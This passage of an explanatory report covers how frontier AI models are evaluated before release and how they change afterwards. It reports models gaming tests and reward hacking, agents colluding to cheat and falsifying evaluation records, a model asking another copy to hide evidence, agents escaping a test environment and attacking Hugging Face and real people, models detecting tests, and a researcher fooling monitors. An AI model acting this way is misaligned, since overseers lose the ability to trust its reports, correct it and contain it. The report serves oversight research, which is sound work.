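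*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes three main ways developers gather the evidence. The quickest, which takes days, is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. If the new model is clearly stronger, they can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most direct method is to simulate much of an attack, for example by having novices do a harmless version of the laboratory work with and without the model. The Forum warns that this may be too expensive to do for every model.

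Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its September models, shows how a threshold can affect a release. Anthropic judged that its new model had reached the CB-1 threshold, the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work. Only vetted users got direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

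Outsiders often can't tell what result would cross a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks between 8 and 34 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The criteria were demanding, but a company that adopted the best practices already found among its peers would have scored 54 percent. The scores cover only what companies had put in writing, so their actual practice may be better or worse.

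Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 drew a similar complaint in November 2026. In one biology exercise, no report produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked what score would have changed Anthropic's mind.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. It published an unusually detailed log.

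| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 4 | METR received an early version of the model |
| November 5 | METR got access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about its training and use |
| November 7 | OpenAI supplied a newer version |
| November 10 | OpenAI answered the most important questions |
| November 11 | OpenAI told METR that the November 7 version was final |
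| November 12 | OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| November 14 | METR sent OpenAI a draft report |

METR collected its main results after the bug warning, two days before it sent the draft. It gave the model software tasks and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. It then fitted a curve to find the "50 percent time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for the earlier GPT-5. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model's estimated success rate reached 80 percent on tasks of about 30 minutes.

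A low score can also mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on each attempt, which was METR's largest budget so far, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest. METR also tried running the model in OpenAI's Codex software, but this seemed to reduce the time horizon to less than an hour, so METR kept its usual setup.

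An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Staff confirmed 14, which METR counted as failures. If METR had counted them as successes and left out seven tasks that seemed faulty, the time horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes.

METR judged the result against two dangers it had chosen itself rather than OpenAI's thresholds. It asked whether, within six months, OpenAI's models could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or could acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. Extending past trends gave a pessimistic estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. It thought a tenfold speedup was unlikely even at 20 hours, partly because people would still have to check the model's code. If checking takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, the work cannot go ten times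 faster.

METR concluded that the risk from these two dangers was low. It relied partly on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR said this review was a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

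OpenAI decided whether to release the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically give such decisions to people who have the authority to refuse a release and are formally responsible for accepting the remaining risk. However, Stelling and colleagues found that the published frameworks often did not make clear who made the final decision.

### The case for a gate at release

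Monitoring a system in use can reveal harm only once it has begun. This may be acceptable for the retailer's refund agent, since the retailer can switch it off and try to recover the money. It is much less acceptable for a model that might give someone a workable method for making a pathogen, because switching the model off would not take the method back. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a developer that can quickly change or withdraw a model can learn from its early use if the risk grows gradually, but that this helps much less if severe harm comes without warning.

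The case for testing before release is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can copy them, try to remove the safeguards and run the model on private computers. The developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. Ongoing authorization depends on an official being able to withdraw an approval, but withdrawing it after the weights are published would not remove the copies people already have.

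A decision before release is also easier to enforce. FedRAMP found it much harder to refuse Microsoft's GCC High once agencies depended on it, and a developer would face similar pressure over a model that many customers had built into their products. Early testing also finds problems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

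### Short access and uncertain results

Outside testers still had little time in 2026. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Three weeks later, METR (2026) again had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds.

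Access also depends on the developer's goodwill, because the British institute has no legal power to demand a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

Even with more time, testers could not try everything that users will, though they can reword their requests, give a model better tools or train it further on similar tasks. UK AISI said in its first-year account that it was still far from being able to claim it had found the most a determined user could achieve. Testers also run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

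Cheating made the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model in June 2026 than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Only the first is below METR's pessimistic projection for April of 13 hours 25 minutes, so the tests could not show whether that forecast had held.

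METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In its system card, OpenAI placed the model below even the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, but treated it as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

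### Models that recognize tests

The 1 percent limit on the refund agent's failure rate held only if the test requests resembled the agent's real work. If a model can tell test requests from real ones and behaves differently in tests, the limit may be wrong from the first day of use, even if nobody changes the system.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which each one was. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

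These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often a model considers this unprompted or whether it then acts differently. The real conversations came from public sources and may not match how any one developer's customers use its models. The study also assumes that the models answered honestly.

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The second model found this in 43 percent of the test records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behavior changed. The 43 percent figure therefore does not show how much worse or better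 the model would behave in real use.

Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends (an alignment assessment) because the model seemed to recognize the test.

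A model may still notice that it is being tested even if it no longer says so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. But METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

### Danger before release

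Even a perfect test at release can come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or agents could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR adds that training is in one respect less reversible than release. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

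METR called testing before release probably necessary, though not sufficient. It agreed that such tests could prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. But it wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at least before widespread internal use. It also called for better forecasts of new models' abilities, stronger security, monitoring inside the company and more disclosure.

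Testing can itself be dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. A release decision could not have prevented this, because the agents acted during the test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work. It said several other organizations had seen agents act in ways their operators did not intend during evaluations.

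The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows another reason to look inside the company. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents. But if a later model appeared to behave better, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR said that testers who see a model only shortly before release cannot find this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

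## 2025 and 2026: how evaluated systems changed afterwards

In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, it made five major updates to the model, all under the same name. Each involved new training, so customers who relied on tests of the original GPT-4o were soon using a different model from the one tested. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days because it had made the model flatter its users.

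### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI had tested that update in several ways, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It ran automated tests of math, coding and conversation, and safety tests focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and how they used it.

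The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users' response than to the testers' concerns.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

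Repeating the tests would not have helped, because OpenAI had only just run them. One weakness was that the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that the update used as a new training signal. A model trained to win users' approval will probably do well in such a trial. OpenAI also thought the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

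The company had considered the update too subtle to announce. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests and treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Grok's instructions

A developer can also change a chatbot without retraining it by editing the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. Elon Musk's company xAI had trouble with such changes three times in 2025. Its chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X, so the results were public.

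In the first case, described by Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, users asked Grok in February to show its reasoning and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

Early on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and it began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI said the next day that the change had bypassed its review process, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). According to The Decoder, the company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

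Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored outdated instructions, including one to reply "just like a human". xAI noticed the offensive posts the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

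xAI then ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. It could have run similar experiments before the update, but they would have needed realistic material. The instructions made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including hate speech, so a test made up of polite questions could have missed the problem. Publishing the prompts was not enough either. Readers could see that xAI had just told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which Czopek links to the episode, but probably not the outdated lines, which came from other code.

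### Faults in the software around Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one fault sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. A second corrupted the output of some servers for several days, and the third affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

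Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that one fault lasted from August 5 to September 4. In it, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to find the bugs. Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the episode. Privacy controls that limited engineers' access to users' conversations also slowed the diagnosis.

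A fault that affects few requests is hard to see in an average score. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and a fault halves its accuracy on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 1 percent of requests, the average falls only to 79.6 percent. If it affects 16 percent, the average is still 73.6 percent, although the model answers only 40 percent of the affected requests correctly.

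Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar decline in early 2026. That April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three product changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What Anthropic's checks had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | March 4 | April 7, after 34 days | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
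| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, which a bug then repeated at every turn | March 26 | April 10, after 15 days | Nothing |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20, after 4 days | Nothing at first |

In the first case, Anthropic knew about the loss of quality and misjudged whether users would accept it. The bug was harder to foresee. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce.

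The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Small drops like this take a lot of testing to confirm. If a model normally completes 80 percent of tasks, an evaluator needs to run about 2,900 tasks before a change and another 2,900 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 77 percent. Running the same tasks both times can reduce that number.

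### One model, two scores

The surrounding software can also make a model look much more capable. This matters more for a release decision, because a developer may have judged the model safe on the grounds that it could not do something.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In November 2026, Mowshowitz quoted the benchmark's organizers as giving OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the adapted one. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists only the 100 percent score.

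OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference that summer. The leaderboard entry for GPT-5.6, dated July 9, shows 7.78 percent. OpenAI was puzzled by the low score and on July 29 published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got beyond the first level in the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation. Within about three weeks, and without new training, the first score had become a poor guide to what the model could do.

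The amount of reasoning a model does on each task can matter as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares six levels of reasoning effort in both setups. These are four of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the adapted setup, effort hardly mattered. An evaluator who varied only the effort, or only the software, would therefore misjudge how much either contributes. The standard run cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at low effort ($38,166), so higher spending does not explain the improvement.

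Better software does not always help, as METR found with OpenAI's Codex program. But customers can keep trying different setups for as long as a model is available, so a test in one setup gives at best a lower limit on what they may achieve.

### Memory and learning during use

A system can also change through use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes memory from continual learning. With memory, software stores information from earlier conversations, or looks up documents, and adds it to what the model reads. The weights stay the same, and an operator can delete a harmful entry. With continual learning, the weights change as people use the model, and nobody knows how to reliably remove one unwanted thing it has learned.

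The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. Its account is therefore a forecast, which it illustrates with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. The assistant gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers ask it legitimate questions about them. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less. It could also learn to recognize evaluations and be more careful during them. What the model learned in safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so new learning could overwrite it.

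The retailer's refund agent would be vulnerable to this if it learned from customer satisfaction, since a refund is an easy way to please a customer. Suppose 0.1 percent of its decisions in January are improper refunds and the rate doubles every month. By May it would be 1.6 percent, above the 1 percent limit that the January test supported. If the retailer repeated the 299 test requests in May, it would have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one improper refund, provided the agent handled them like real ones.

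If a model learns from every interaction, frequent testing could teach it to pass the tests. Testing a separate copy would avoid this. The Initiative also suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version, logging what it learns, and keeping safety behavior in a part of the model that doesn't learn. It would like to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there, but the tools for this don't exist yet.

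The Initiative considers an evaluation of a model with fixed weights valid until the next update, which is too generous. The faults in Claude's servers and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores both occurred without any change to the weights. Memory can also alter behavior, even though an operator can erase it. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

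### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, but customers increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

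Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

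In one experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, even though an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed them a method that worked. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents given the same warning, 20 percent cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent cheated when it was marked as accepted.

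Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

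Cheating could carry over to a new task if the agent remembered the old one. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect, at least in this test.

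These percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80 percent of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting. The experiments show that a low rate of cheating by one agent is weak evidence of how often a team will cheat, even when the weights and the rule against cheating stay the same.

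### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In 2026, OpenAI models left an internal test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that outside evaluators investigated the incident at OpenAI in July and August. As in the British institute's cyber evaluation, the harm occurred during testing, so a release decision could not have prevented it. Charnock and colleagues attribute this and similar incidents to weak monitoring and containment, which independent experts had not meaningfully examined beforehand.

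OpenAI used the incident to design a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 percent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. METR and OpenAI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but this test did not exist until after the incident.

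The improvement looks large, but as with the refund agent's clean results in January, a score of zero rules out less if there were few attempts. Now that GPT-6 Astra has passed, the test will be most useful for checking whether later versions show the same behavior.

### What a repeated test would catch

These cases can't show how often evaluations fail. They became known because something went wrong in public or a developer chose to explain it. An update that failed its tests and never reached users would usually stay private. The cases are more useful for identifying which kinds of change a repeated test could detect.

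| Cause | Would repeating the old test catch it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Yes, for behavior the test already covers; it missed GPT-4o's sycophancy | Monitoring of early use, then a new test |
| New instructions | Often, if the test runs on the live service with realistic material | A way to detect changes that bypass review |
| Faults in some servers or sessions | Rarely, because averages hide them | User reports, and results broken down by server and type of session |
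| Better software or more reasoning | Only if the test uses the new setup | Knowledge of the setups customers use |
| Learning during use | Yes, unless the model recognizes the test | Logs of what the model has learned |
| Influence between agents | No, if the test involves one agent | Tests of whole teams, and monitoring of their shared work |
| Actions during internal testing | No, because the harm can happen during the test | Containment and live monitoring |

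Repeated tests are most clearly useful after a known change to something the developer already measures. They can be inexpensive to run if automated. xAI might have caught Grok's odd replies about South Africa within minutes by asking the live service a few ordinary questions. Monitoring is necessary when nobody knows the system has changed, the fault affects only some users, or nobody has thought to test for the behavior.

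Much of the monitoring in these cases consisted of user complaints. Complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which many people noticed and disliked, within days, but took weeks to expose some of the faults in Claude. They would work badly for the dangers that capability thresholds address, because someone who gets forbidden help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

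## 2026: periodic reports and evaluators inside the companies

If a harm would not lead to complaints, someone has to keep looking for it after release. In 2026, Anthropic began reporting every few months on the risks of all its public models. That year, both it and OpenAI briefly let outside evaluators work in their offices.

Anthropic had tried a fixed schedule before, in its first safety policy, from 2023, which called for new evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it finished one round three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The weak tests matter much more than the three-day delay, because recent results produced on a short schedule can be less reliable than older ones.

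### What triggers a new assessment

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires a "Risk Report" every three to six months. Each report covers every public model, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses much greater risks than those it has already reported on. Anthropic must describe the models' abilities and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose where its practices departed from the previous report.

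A report may be up to 30 days out of date when it is published. If the next one follows six months later, a change made just after the first report's cutoff could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research. But this promise does not clearly cover a public Claude model that becomes much more capable through better software, as GPT-5.6 did on ARC-AGI-3.

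OpenAI ties its reports to releases. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to publish its findings with each frontier model. An internal safety group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to deploy. The underlying policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a second framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

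Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the level of ability that would require stronger safeguards. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the company said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the September 2025 version, describes a fuller risk assessment triggered by a new model's first outside release or by "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes it as an improvement overall, but calls its new governance section "thin" and says it still relies on the company's own judgment.

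| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest framework | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025; new version in preparation in August 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| What triggers an assessment | The calendar, a much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | A frontier model release | A new model's first outside release, or a material gain in ability (2025 wording) |
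| How often reports are due | Every three to six months | With each frontier release | Assessments follow releases and gains in ability |
| Who outside the company is involved | The public sees a redacted report; outside reviewers see nearly all of it in some cases | The public sees the findings; outside evaluators take part "when available and feasible" | Outside parties take part "where required or appropriate" |

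All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Federal agencies can also define a "significant change" for themselves, but an authorizing official outside the vendor can disagree.

### Who reviews Anthropic's reports

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

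The reviewers get an almost complete copy of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, the risks and the redactions. By then, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have approved the report and decided whether development and deployment may continue. The review can therefore expose a bad decision but does not delay it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before its board and the Trust consider a report.

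Anthropic also commissions a compliance review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. The rule that at least 200 employees see the full report may be a better internal check, because they can object if the public version is misleading.

In May 2026, METR published an outside review of one section of Anthropic's February report. Even so, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, concludes that the new reports make the company more transparent but "still largely rely on self-reporting".

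### Four levels of assurance

An outside review can mean anything from reading a company's report to checking its records for fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, auditors need more evidence and more direct access to it. The evidence might include the internal workings of models, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and data on how a company uses its computing power.

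| Level | What the auditors examine | How far they rely on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems, for a limited time | Heavily | The best existing practice, proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | Less, because they see more non-public information | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | They take few of its claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
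| AAL-4 | The same, with continuous verification | They can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor nearly all the work its AI agents do internally. An auditor at the first level might check that the claim is consistent with figures the company supplies. At the second, the auditor could ask to see which activities the figures leave out. A more demanding audit would recalculate coverage from the original logs, and the most demanding would also establish that nobody had altered the logs.

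The definition behind such a figure matters. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of its traffic went unmonitored, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. This is close to Srivastava's proposal for tracking which evidence a model update makes stale, but it applies to the whole company. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in settings and model behavior. The four levels are still a proposal, and reaching the top two requires some research that nobody has done.

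### METR's work across four companies

METR tried a company-wide approach in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

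METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its reassuring findings could soon be out of date.

The companies had no right to approve the report before publication, although METR removed some supporting details without marking each omission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that repeating such an assessment is a much more promising way to study misaligned models than testing each one at release. METR is describing the value of its own work, but the argument is sound for agents that developers use internally before any release.

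### The first two embedded assessments

For one part of that project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The second took place at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group |
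| Time | Three weeks | Six days, over three visits |
| Scope | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | Seven questions about the agents' behavior during the incident |
| Result | Previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring | An independent account of what the agents did and why |
| Not covered | The rest of the monitoring; METR's account mentions no test of how staff handled alerts | Safeguards, the extent of the breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |

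At Anthropic, the researcher played a misbehaving AI model and was able to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard because the monitors would also read their written reasoning. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses within a day. METR's report describes no formal way to take the matter further if Anthropic had refused.

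The evaluators visiting OpenAI originally planned to spend two days on site. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had compiled the data and then to provide a fuller set. They started with about 285 records of individual agents' work and ended with about 1,300, so a review that stopped on schedule would have missed more than three-quarters of them. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

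The evaluators interviewed nine researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. The records were so long that the evaluators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, including errors that the evaluators did not notice for some time.

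METR also found that agents meant to work separately had cooperated on a large scale to cheat on their tests and had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records. The falsifications it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues' highest level addresses deception by the company, but at OpenAI the company was cooperating and the models had tampered with the evidence.

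The two assessments totaled about 33 person-days on site, 15 at Anthropic and 18 at OpenAI. They showed that outside evaluators working inside a developer can find problems, but they did not examine most of either company's internal use of AI.

### The case for staying

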